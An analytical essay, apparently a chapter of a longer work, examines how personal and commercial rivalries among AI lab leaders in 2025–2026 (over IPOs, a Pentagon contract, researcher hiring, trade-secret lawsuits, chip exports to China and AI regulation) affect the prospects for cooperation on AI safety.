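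By 2026, both companies were racing to list their shares. Anthropic announced on 1 June that it had filed confidentially with US regulators, and OpenAI followed a week later. Daily Sabah reports that Altman clashed with his finance chief, Sarah Friar, over whether OpenAI could meet the requirements in time. According to three people familiar with the matter, he told her to work it out or hire bankers and lawyers who could. Friar later told advisers that the leadership agreed on the timing, and Altman said on CNBC that he didn't want to rush.

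Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Its market value at the end of the day was about $1.27 trillion, according to 钛媒体's *硅谷最昂贵的一场分手*. Anthropic and OpenAI had an ordinary reason to hurry, because the first to list could influence how investors value both companies. Personal hostility may have added to the urgency, but the reported decisions can be explained without it.

The listing race produced another accusation in April, when OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, told staff that Anthropic's revenue figures were inflated. Anthropic counts everything its customers pay as revenue, including money that then goes to partners such as Amazon and Google, while OpenAI counts only what remains after paying Microsoft. Anthropic replied that its method follows established accounting practice. Listed companies must publish audited accounts and explain how they count revenue, so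 investors don't need to trust either chief executive to resolve this, but no comparable system yet exists for claims about AI safety.

### The quarrels of 2026

Anthropic ran several satirical advertisements during the Super Bowl in February 2026. Their titles were "Deception", "Betrayal", "Treachery" and "Violation", and their slogan was "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude", according to Fortune (2026). They didn't name OpenAI, but OpenAI was planning to sell advertising in ChatGPT. eWeek reports that Altman called them "clearly dishonest" because he thought they misrepresented how that advertising would work. Anthropic was now publicly using a once-private complaint about Altman's honesty to sell a product, but there is no sign that the campaign changed either company's advertising plans.

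Three days before the game, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenAI had released the competing GPT-5.3-Codex less than an hour later (Tech Brew, 2026). The timing may have been deliberate, but both models must have been nearly ready, so the rivalry moved the announcements by a few days at most.

Later that month, the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, invited the technology executives at an AI summit to join hands on stage. Altman and Amodei, who were standing next to each other, did not. They "could only bring themselves to awkwardly touch elbows", according to DT Next's *For OpenAI’s Altman, Anthropic’s Amodei competition getting deeply personal*, a reprint of a New York Times report. The photograph became a symbol of the feud, but it is little evidence of what either man would sign. The two companies still worked together on AI safety.

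The Pentagon quarrel had much higher stakes. Anthropic wanted its contract to prevent the military from using its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Defence officials replied that a private company should not control how the military operates. Talks collapsed on 27 February, and within hours Altman announced OpenAI's own deal with the Pentagon. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which barred its technology from defence contract work.

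In a memo to employees, Amodei called OpenAI's deal "safety theater", according to The Information's *Anthropic CEO Memo* (2026). He described OpenAI's public statements as "mendacious" and "an example of who they really are". He also accused Altman of giving President Trump "dictator-style praise". After the memo leaked, Amodei apologised for its tone. Altman said he had been trying to calm the dispute and prevent a much worse outcome. He conceded that OpenAI shouldn't have rushed the announcement, which "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

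Amodei could take these events as further evidence that Altman presented commercial decisions as principled ones, while Altman could see another attack on his character in return for trying to help. The memo shows how little Amodei trusted Altman's account of the deal, but it doesn't show that distrust caused the deal. OpenAI had an obvious commercial reason to sign, whatever Altman thought of Amodei.

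If both labs had insisted on the same limits, the Pentagon would have found it harder to replace Anthropic with OpenAI, though it could still have turned to other companies. At the time, employees of Google and OpenAI wrote in an open letter that the government was trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in" (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Open letter from employees of Google and OpenAI in support of Anthropic*). They argued that this strategy would work only if none of them knew where the others stood, and they published the letter to show their support for Anthropic's position.

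The employees were describing an assurance game. It is unclear whether Altman and Amodei ever discussed holding out for the same terms, so the episode can't show that distrust blocked such an agreement. The episode probably made a later agreement harder, because Amodei had seen OpenAI sign within hours of Anthropic's refusal and had told his whole company what he thought the signing revealed.

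## Hostility over hiring and trade secrets

Anthropic's founders negotiated with OpenAI over how long they could recruit its staff, because a frontier lab depends on its researchers almost as much as on its chips. The labs have fought over researchers ever since, sometimes in court. Most of this is ordinary rivalry, but it can look like enmity because a researcher who joins one lab has to leave another, so one lab gains roughly what the other loses.

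### Few researchers, few legal barriers

Training a frontier model costs so much that few people have ever directed the work. They learn things that seldom appear in papers, such as which promising ideas failed and how to tell early that a training run is going wrong. A researcher who got even 1 per cent more out of the chips that Google rents from SpaceX would add about $110 million a year in value. Pay that looks absurd can therefore make commercial sense, especially for a lab that has fallen behind.

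In many places an employer can slow such moves with a non-compete agreement, which bars someone from joining a competitor for a time after leaving. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind held some of its British staff to non-competes of up to a year. California, where most of the American labs are based, enforces almost no such agreements. *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer, 2006) used US survey data on college-educated men in the computer industry and found that those in Silicon Valley changed employers about 40 per cent more often than average. Computer workers elsewhere in California also moved often, which is consistent with the state's law being a cause.

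The labs can't lawfully promise not to recruit from one another either. A lab that wants to keep its people can pay them more, or it can accuse those who leave of taking trade secrets. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* think companies are turning to such accusations because they are competing for engineers and because other intellectual property law gives AI little protection.

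### Meta's recruiting drive of 2025

Meta had fallen behind rival AI labs by the spring of 2025, and Mark Zuckerberg began personally recruiting for a new superintelligence lab. In June, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, joined Meta to run the lab.

That month, Sam Altman said on his brother's podcast that Meta had offered many OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million and even more in yearly pay. He added that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted so far. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told his staff that Altman was being dishonest, according to The Verge. Bosworth said that only a few people in senior roles could expect that much, and that the money was not simply a signing bonus. Lucas Beyer, one of three researchers who left OpenAI's Zurich office for Meta,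 also denied that the three had received $100 million signing bonuses.

Some offers seem to have been larger than Altman's figure. The New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, turned down about $125 million over four years and then accepted about $250 million. The Wall Street Journal reported an offer to Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Mira Murati's lab, Thinking Machines, that could have been worth $1.5 billion over at least six years. Meta called that description inaccurate and ridiculous. Both figures came from unnamed sources. Packages like these also consist largely of shares and depend on performance, so two people can honestly describe the same offer very differently.

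Zuckerberg's memo of 30 June named 11 recruits. Seven came from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind and one from Anthropic. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote to his staff that he felt "as if someone has broken into our home and stolen something", and promised to review their pay. Altman told employees that Meta's behaviour was "somewhat distasteful" and that it had failed to get the people it most wanted. Wired published both messages.

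The other leaders were calmer. Dario Amodei said in an interview that July that Anthropic would not break its pay scale to match individual offers, because it would be unfair to pay one person ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague. Demis Hassabis had also lost staff to Meta, but he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that its approach was probably rational for a company that was behind. Altman had lost more people than Hassabis, and he and Bosworth were both speaking partly to employees they wanted to keep.

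Not all of the recruits stayed. Two researchers who had come from OpenAI went back within a month, Wired reported in August 2025. OpenAI took them back, which suggests that its managers did not see everyone who joined Meta as an enemy. Tulloch refused Meta's first offer, joined in October 2025 and left in September 2026. Albergotti (2026) reports in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* that he delayed leaving until Meta launched its Muse models. Others have stayed longer, and one of the seven from OpenAI, Shengjia Zhao, became the new lab's chief scientist within weeks of arriving.

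### The moves of 2026

In 2026 the most prominent recruits went mainly to OpenAI and Anthropic. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, announced on 19 May that he was joining Anthropic. Noam Shazeer left Google for OpenAI on 18 June, and John Jumper left Google DeepMind for Anthropic the next day. Google had paid about $2.7 billion to bring Shazeer back from his own start-up less than two years earlier, according to 钛媒体. Altman publicly welcomed Shazeer as someone he had wanted to work with since OpenAI's first day. A year earlier, Altman had called Meta's recruiting distasteful. Losing Shazeer must have hurt Google at least as much as Meta's recruiting hurt OpenAI, so Altman's complaint was probably more about losing people than about principle.

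Some researchers have moved between labs several times. Luke Metz left OpenAI for Thinking Machines, returned to OpenAI early in 2026, and joined Meta in August, as Fried (2026) reported in *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*.

Personal hostility between chief executives explains few of these moves. Shazeer first left Google in 2021 because it would not release a chatbot he had helped build. 钛媒体's interpretation, as an outsider, is that Google loses researchers because its advertising business is a poor match for what they want to do.

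Researchers can move easily between labs and like to work on the most capable models, so a lab that paused while a rival secretly continued could lose staff as well as time once the rival's better model came out. In the assurance game, lowering the cheated lab's payoff from 0 to −1 to account for this raises the trust a lab needs before pausing from 67 per cent to 75 per cent, even if the leaders get on well.

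### What a plaintiff must prove

Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, a company has to show that it had a trade secret and took reasonable steps to keep it secret, and that the defendant acquired, disclosed or used it by improper means. Source code and unpublished training methods can qualify as trade secrets, but knowledge common in the field cannot.

The last requirement is hard to meet when the defendant is the new employer. Some American states accept "inevitable disclosure", the argument that a person doing a similar job for a competitor is bound to use what they know. California's courts reject it because it would in effect bring back non-competes. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, by the trade-secret lawyer Sarah Tishler, explains that a plaintiff in California must point to something the new employer did, not only to what its recruits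 did before they arrived.

A plaintiff who can show that a trade secret was stolen may still be unable to show that the defendant used it. When a salesman takes a customer list, the customers soon get calls, but nobody can tell from a finished AI model whether a stolen training method improved it. Courts sometimes accept indirect evidence. In a 2019 case about self-driving cars, a judge granted an injunction partly because the defendant had demonstrated advanced driving only ten weeks after the plaintiff's former employee left, which an expert considered impossible without the stolen code. This inference is harder to draw for frontier labs because they all improve quickly anyway.

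### xAI's suits

On 28 August 2025, xAI sued Xuechen Li, one of its first engineers. According to PPC Land's *xAI sues former engineer for allegedly stealing ChatGPT beating technology*, he was responsible for parts of all xAI's technology. The company alleged that he copied its confidential files to personal storage on 25 July and resigned three days later to join OpenAI. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) adds that he had just sold about $7 million of xAI shares. xAI said he admitted the theft in writing with a criminal lawyer present. Li has denied wrongdoing.

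Judge Rita Lin issued a temporary order on 2 September that barred Li from working for OpenAI until xAI confirmed that he no longer had any of its confidential information. OpenAI withdrew its job offer. The FBI had searched Li's home, car and hotel room the day before xAI sued, and he refused to answer many of xAI's questions, saying the answers might incriminate him. xAI's lawsuit against him was still pending in June 2026.

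xAI sued OpenAI itself in September 2025. Eight people had left xAI for OpenAI that summer, and xAI alleged that Li and another engineer had copied source code around the time they accepted their offers. It also alleged that several of the eight had dealt with the same OpenAI recruiter over Signal, an encrypted messaging service. OpenAI replied that its recruiting was routine, that Li had never worked there, and that the other engineer had deleted the files before he started.

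Lin dismissed the case on 24 February 2026 but allowed xAI to try again. According to Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi's claims of trade secret theft* (2026), she concluded that xAI had sued the wrong party, even if the employees had stolen something important. xAI had partly caused this problem by keeping Li out of OpenAI, which made it implausible that OpenAI had used anything he took.

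xAI then asked for six months to investigate. OpenAI called this an attempt to "bully" former employees, and Lin refused, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026). The next version of the complaint concentrated on a presentation that Li had given while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI argued that OpenAI wanted to learn the methods behind Grok 4, its newest model. On 15 June, Lin dismissed the case for good. Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes her as saying that a ruling for xAI could expose employers to liability "any time they inquire about a candidate's past work".

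In July, xAI gave notice of an appeal, which is now before the Ninth Circuit, and OpenAI asked Lin to make xAI pay more than $1 million of OpenAI's legal costs (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*). OpenAI's request depends on showing that xAI acted in bad faith, which for most courts means that the claim was baseless and the motive improper. Judges rarely find bad faith. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit overturned one such award because nobody had shown an improper motive, even though the claim had no merit.

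OpenAI called xAI's suit against it part of Elon Musk's "ongoing campaign of harassment", but the evidence of hostility is mixed. Any company would probably have sued an engineer it believed had taken its source code, and Judge Lin thought xAI's case against Li strong enough for an emergency order. The suit against OpenAI looks more like hostility, because xAI continued after the judge had told it what its case lacked, and still couldn't supply it. But xAI may have hoped that the court would let it search OpenAI's files, which is often the only way to prove that a company has used stolen trade secrets.

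### Apple's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026, Apple sued OpenAI and two of its employees, accusing them of taking secrets about unreleased products to help OpenAI build consumer devices. Apple is not a frontier lab and had no founding quarrel with OpenAI. The two companies had been partners since 2024, with ChatGPT built into Apple's software. About 400 people have moved from Apple to OpenAI. Apple's lawyer told the court that only "a few bad apples" among them had taken anything, according to Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026), a Bloomberg report.

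Apple has done better than xAI. In October, the judge said he was "highly likely" to forbid the use of Apple's information. Levytam's *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed not to use the disputed secrets and to have 14 employees' devices copied for inspection. OpenAI countersued on 27 November, accusing Apple of obtaining OpenAI's secrets through an employee who spent six months at OpenAI and then returned to Apple. OpenAI had said earlier that he sent himself more than 100 confidential files, but Apple said it had found no evidence of this. OpenAI also called Apple's employment rules "a trap that can be sprung" whenever Apple wants to slow a competitor, according to Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it* (2026). The trial is due to begin on 19 July 2027.

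In both the xAI and Apple cases, OpenAI told the court that it neither needed nor wanted the other company's secrets, and accused that company of trying to frighten staff who might leave. Apple and OpenAI ended up in court within two years despite having a working partnership, so xAI would quite possibly have sued OpenAI even if Musk and Altman had never met.

A company can also benefit from suing when its case is weak. *Reputations for Toughness in Patent Enforcement* (Agarwal, Ganco and Ziedonis, 2009) studied American semiconductor companies from 1973 to 2003, using patent citations to trace what firms learned from inventors they hired. It found that firms learned less from inventors who came from companies with a reputation for suing over patents. Trade-secret suits might have a similar effect by making new recruits and their managers more careful, which would give a company a reason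 to sue even without a grudge.

### Access to rivals' models

A lab can also lose knowledge even if no employees leave, because a competitor can distil its model by training another model on its answers to many questions. Labs therefore forbid customers to use their models to build competing ones. But a rival's safety test looks similar to distillation, because the testers also send many questions and keep the answers.

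Wired reported in early August 2025 that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude through its API, the connection that lets other software use a model. Anthropic said OpenAI's engineers had been using its coding tools, in breach of its terms, shortly before the release of GPT-5. OpenAI replied that testing competitors' models was standard practice and that Anthropic still had access to OpenAI's API. Anthropic said it would keep allowing access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. Later that month, the two labs published results from testing each other's models.

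The complaint therefore didn't prevent safety testing, though it could easily make the next test slower to arrange. Limiting the number of exchanges would remove some of the risk of distillation, since a safety test needs far fewer than the more than 16 million, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, that Anthropic counted when it accused three Chinese labs of distillation in February 2026. Named accounts and a promise to delete the answers would also help, but a lab would still have to trust its rival not to learn from what the testers had seen.

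### What people carry between labs

People who change jobs may also make cooperation easier, because they know and perhaps like their former colleagues. The best direct evidence comes from the drug industry. Wagner and Goossen (2018), in *Knowing Me, Knowing You*, followed 42 large pharmaceutical companies over 16 years and found that a company that had hired a competitor's inventors was more likely to form a research alliance with that competitor afterwards. The link was stronger when the inventors brought more knowledge of their old employer's technology, and weaker when the two companies already knew each other's work well.

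The hiring may not have caused the alliances, because companies already interested in each other may hire from each other before forming one. Frontier labs also know a good deal about one another's methods, and the link between hiring and alliances was weaker among companies that did. A drug alliance usually makes money for both sides, while a limit on the pace of AI development would cost both sides money, at least at first.

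The lab that loses people may benefit as well. *Should Auld Acquaintance Be Forgot?* (Corredoira and Rosenkopf, 2010) examined semiconductor patents and found that companies drew more on a competitor's inventions after their own employees had gone to work there, presumably because former colleagues kept talking. The effect was stronger between distant companies than between neighbours, so it may be modest for labs that are mostly in and around San Francisco.

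Job changes also create opportunities for lawsuits. *A Statistical Analysis of Trade Secret Litigation in Federal Courts* (Almeling et al., 2010) found that more than 85 per cent of cases accused an employee or a business partner. The study counted lawsuits, not job changes, so it doesn't show how often a move leads to a suit. Apple's own estimate of a few culprits among 400 suggests that a move seldom justifies one.

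Researchers who move between AI labs bring safety ideas along with their other knowledge. Jan Leike, a safety researcher who left OpenAI for Anthropic, would presumably find it easier than a stranger to agree with his former colleagues on how to test a model. But he left because he thought OpenAI was neglecting safety, and people who leave for such reasons take their complaints with them. SignalFire, a venture-capital firm that tracks employment records, estimated in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse. Anthropic therefore has many people who know OpenAI well, some of whom left because they distrusted its leaders, while OpenAI has far fewer who have worked at Anthropic.

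Confidentiality agreements also limit what friends at different labs can tell each other. An engineer who finds a dangerous flaw and tells a former colleague at another lab may be breaking one, and the case against Li shows how badly such an accusation can go for an individual. Labs could reduce this risk with little effort by telling their safety staff in writing which findings they may share and with whom.

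## Public quarrels over regulation and export controls

AI leaders also argue in public about what governments should do. This matters for safety agreements because a testing standard or a limit on the pace of AI development would probably need a law or at least official approval, and politicians may do nothing if the companies contradict one another. But people can argue fiercely about policy without distrusting each other.

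### Telling a policy dispute from a personal one

If a leader's position serves the company's commercial interest, someone else in the same job would probably take it too, so a grudge isn't needed to explain it. The leader may still be sincere. A position that costs the company money needs another explanation, which could be conviction or hostility.

Dates also help, because a view that someone held before a falling-out can't have come from it, although the falling-out may have hardened it. Consistency matters too, since someone who really objects to licensing AI models should object just as much when a friend proposes it.

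Elon Musk would probably have supported SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, even without his feud with Sam Altman, though he may have enjoyed it more because OpenAI opposed it. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophes. Musk endorsed it on 26 August, three weeks after suing OpenAI for the second time, which makes the endorsement look like a swipe at Altman. However, the bill would also have covered Musk's own company, xAI, and he had urged American governors to regulate AI in July 2017, when he was still on OpenAI's board.

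### Huang and Amodei on chips for China

Jensen Huang co-founded and runs Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI models. He and Dario Amodei got on badly before they disagreed in public. *Anthropic CEO called Jensen Huang 'kind of Trump-like' during heated dinner* (Freedman, 2026) describes a 2022 meeting that Kevin Roose recounts in his book. In this account, Huang called an Anthropic executive a "bean counter" after a comparison with Google's chips.

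The public dispute began with export controls. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. In April 2025, Anthropic asked the government to tighten the rules, and said that smugglers had hidden chips in fake baby bumps and among live lobsters. Nvidia dismissed these stories as "tall tales". In May, Huang said "export control was a failure" (Dyos, 2025, *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips*).

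In June, Huang turned from the policy to Amodei's motives. He told reporters in Paris that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said. "One, he believes that AI is so scary that only they should do it," he said, and added that Amodei thought AI was too expensive for anyone else to build. Anthropic replied that Amodei "has never claimed that 'only Anthropic' can build safe and powerful AI" (both quoted in Nolan, 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything*).

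Huang was milder in July. He called Amodei and other leaders who gave warnings "really, really consequential and smart people", but said that "scaring people goes too far", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). Amodei was no milder on a podcast at the end of that month, when he called the idea that he wanted to control the industry "the most outrageous lie I've ever heard". Nvidia responded that "lobbying for regulatory capture against open source will only stifle innovation" (both quoted in Lichtenberg (2025), *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*).

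In the winter, President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China in return for a 25 per cent cut for the government (SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic boss Dario Amodei slams Trump over 'crazy' decision* (2026)). "I think this is crazy," Amodei said at Davos in January. "It's a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" (quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026)). In April, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put a version of the comparison to Huang, who called it "lunacy".

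Amodei believes AI will soon be the main source of military and economic power. Chips are the input China finds hardest to make, so he thinks democracies should share them among themselves and deny them to rivals. Huang told Patel that China already has enough chips, because it can link many weaker ones together and has plenty of energy to run them. He argued that refusing to sell would only give Huawei, the Chinese chipmaker, a market of its own. Developers there would write software for Huawei's chips, and the world might eventually adopt them. He complained that the policy gave up the Chinese market "all for the benefit of one company".

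The two men mainly disagree about whether Nvidia's chips would add to China's computing power or just replace Huawei's chips. If Huawei can make as many chips as Chinese labs want, export controls cost Nvidia sales and achieve little. If it can't, each Nvidia chip lets a Chinese lab train a somewhat better model. Patel said that Huawei's chip had a half to a third of the H200's performance and that Chinese founders complained of shortages. Huang answered that Chinese companies use twice as many chips, but he also said they wanted Nvidia's chips because those were better. When Patel replied that better chips meant more computing power, Huang said, "of course we're going to send them compute. So what?" Huang was conceding much of Amodei's point, although his worry about losing developers could still outweigh it.

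Huang's position closely matches Nvidia's interest. He has said that Nvidia once had 95 per cent of the Chinese market, according to Fortune's *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China* (2025). Amodei's position is also convenient, because Anthropic competes with Chinese labs that need chips. But it has put him at odds with an investor in his own company. Nvidia agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and two months later he compared Nvidia's sales to nuclear proliferation.

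Huang and Amodei also argue their positions against other people. Huang used the same arguments on Patel and was nearly as rude to him, calling his extremes "childish". Amodei aimed his remarks at Davos at the Trump administration as much as at Nvidia. The policy dispute would probably exist even if the two had never met. Huang's claim about what Amodei secretly wants is personal, and it isn't evidence for or against sending the chips to China.

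Evidence has since changed Huang's mind about smuggling. Senators from both parties questioned him about it on 3 December 2026 (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*), and PBS News reported that he now believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips. He hadn't changed his mind about legal chip sales to China. *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that he was still defending them the day before the hearing and that Amodei still opposed them.

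### Sacks and "regulatory capture"

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, became the White House's AI and cryptocurrency "czar" in 2025. On 14 October that year, he replied to a post in which Jack Clark of Anthropic had called AI a "real and mysterious creature". Sacks accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025).

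When Sacks repeated the charge of regulatory capture in August, Fortune (2026) explained that it meant using fear of AI to get strict rules that Anthropic can easily follow and smaller competitors can't. Strict rules can favour larger companies in this way because a fixed cost takes up less of their revenue. If following a rule cost every company a hypothetical $20 million a year, that would be 4 per cent of revenue for a company with $500 million and 0.04 per cent for one with $50 billion.

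Amodei answered in a public statement that October. He pointed out that SB 53, a California law Anthropic had supported, exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption. He added that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense.

The exemption is a good answer for small start-ups but a weaker one for open models, which anyone can download. Amodei wants the government to be able to reverse a model's release, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already copied. In July 2026, Sacks said that labelling Chinese open models as stolen would "put a dagger through the heart" of American open-source development, and that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition" (*David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026)). Anthropic would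 gain commercially from weaker open models, whatever its reasons for worrying about them.

Anthropic's interest in regulation predates this quarrel, since Amodei wrote two public letters about SB 1047 in 2024, before Sacks joined the government. Sacks's dislike of regulation also extends beyond Anthropic. Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks told both companies in September 2026 to slow down without asking for anything in return. Party politics probably sharpened the dispute. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) noted that Amodei had publicly supported Kamala Harris, Trump's opponent in 2024. It also raised the question of whether Sacks was a hypocrite, given his own ties to wealthy technology investors, and whether Anthropic was one for raising billions to build what it fears.

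### State laws and federal override

The labs have disagreed about state laws since at least 2024. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, without fully endorsing it. Newsom vetoed the bill.

SB 53, which followed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed it three weeks before Newsom signed it in September. OpenAI did not endorse it, and asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they followed comparable federal or European arrangements. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's similar RAISE Act that December. OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support for it while asking for a federal law.

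Companies that operate in every state have a reason to prefer one federal law to fifty state ones. The argument is about what should replace the state laws. In March 2025, OpenAI asked the federal government for relief from state rules in return for voluntary cooperation. When Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation that spring, Amodei called it "too blunt".

OpenAI's position on regulation has changed more than its relations with Anthropic have. Altman suggested licences for powerful models in 2023, said in May 2025 that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous", and by September 2026 was asking for heavier regulation again. He and Amodei were on bad terms throughout, so political conditions and the growing capability of the models explain these changes better than their quarrel does.

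Musk's lawsuit did affect this debate. In 2025, OpenAI subpoenaed Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that had worked on SB 53 and supported part of Musk's case. Calvin said OpenAI wanted his private messages about the bill and was using the lawsuit to intimidate critics. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was funding Encode. The subpoena may have frightened other advocates, but it did not stop the bill.

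### The June essay and the leaked bill

In June 2026, Amodei decided that transparency laws were no longer enough. *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes regulating powerful models like aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test them for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release. Amodei also called for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions" and for tighter chip controls.

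Anthropic published a more detailed framework with the essay. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the framework would cover developers that train models using more than 10^25 arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. It also proposed rating and assigning evaluators, so that companies couldn't choose a lenient one. Congress would override state law only if the federal rules were at least as strict.

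Other labs were fairly receptive to these ideas, and Altman's and Hassabis's own plans also included independent testing. Huang rejected the whole approach. "We don't need any new laws," he said that September (Stanciuc, 2026, *"We don't need any new laws," Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*). *AI labs ask to be slowed, Congress stirs* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that he also suggested warnings about AI cyberattacks were partly a sales pitch.

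Altman and Amodei have one of the worst personal relationships in the industry, but on regulation they were now closer to each other than to Huang. A leader's personal history with Amodei is therefore a poor predictor of whether the two agree on policy.

On 16 October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which could halt the model for 45 days (Rijo, 2026, *Draft bill tied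 to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*).

Safety advocates attacked Anthropic's draft. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, compares it with the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan had introduced in July. Both bills would require outside evaluation and override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. But Anthropic's draft had no licensing for evaluators, barred the court from deferring to the Commerce Department, and would have prevented states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. Calvin said it made him "viscerally angry". Hashim did credit the draft with better provisions on security and automated research.

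Anthropic said the draft represented its June framework, but that is hard to accept for the parts about evaluators and state law. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, soon conceded that the language on state law was "not precise enough". Stanciuc (2026) reported that the company would revise the draft (*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Amodei later agreed that the matter could have been handled better (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). The backlash came mainly from people who usually agree with Anthropic, not from Altman, Musk or Hassabis.

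The draft doesn't fit Sacks's theory well, because a company seeking rules that only it could meet would be unlikely to propose weaker rules than Congress was already considering. Ordinary self-interest explains the draft better. Hashim thinks it also reflects how the government had treated Anthropic, punishing the company in the Pentagon quarrel. If so, distrust of officials, rather than of a rival lab, weakened a safety proposal.

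### Money in the 2026 elections

People at OpenAI and Anthropic have also funded opposing political groups. Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million in 2025 to Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes most state regulation of AI. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz was the other main backer, and the fund said it had raised $125 million that year. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Brad Carson, a former congressman who helps lead that effort, is among those Amodei thanks for comments on his June essay.

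The two sides opposed each other in a New York congressional primary over the candidacy of Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act. By late February, Leading the Future had spent more than $1 million on advertisements against him, while a group linked to Public First Action was spending $450,000 to support him.

The spending may partly continue the old OpenAI quarrel, since Brockman and Amodei clashed when they worked together, but Andreessen Horowitz had no part in that quarrel and also gave tens of millions of dollars. The New York Times reported that Meta, which had no part in it either, planned to spend $65 million on state elections. OpenAI told its staff that the company itself would not fund such groups. It had supported the RAISE Act when Hochul signed it, but Brockman's money was helping to defeat the law's sponsor.

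### What the quarrels cost

No AI bill has demonstrably failed because these leaders were at odds. SB 1047 comes closest, since the labs were openly divided over it. But Newsom objected that it singled out the largest models, and investors and prominent Democrats opposed it too. Anthropic's hesitation came from doubts about the bill's design, and OpenAI and Google had commercial reasons to resist it.

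The ban on state laws failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Many state officials and child-safety groups had fought it, so Amodei's objection can only have been a small part of the reason. Congress had not passed the FRONTIER Act when Anthropic's draft leaked. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the earlier version of that act would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. House Democrats rejected it within hours, and unions and consumer advocates also opposed it, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). SB 53 and the RAISE Act became law during some of the worst quarrels.

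The labs have more plausibly lost a joint position on chip exports. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI stopped supporting export controls while Anthropic continued. Trump might have found it harder to approve the H200 sales if both labs had objected. But he wanted the revenue, Nvidia was lobbying for the sales, and OpenAI depends on Nvidia's chips. Better relations between Altman and Amodei might not have changed any of this.

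Sacks's hostility may have done more harm than the rivalry between labs, because the government can grant permissions that no competitor can. Semafor reported in late 2025 that the Trump administration saw Anthropic as a drag on America's lead over China. Officials who believe Anthropic uses safety to hurt its competitors have a reason to refuse the company an antitrust waiver, even if every other lab wants one too.

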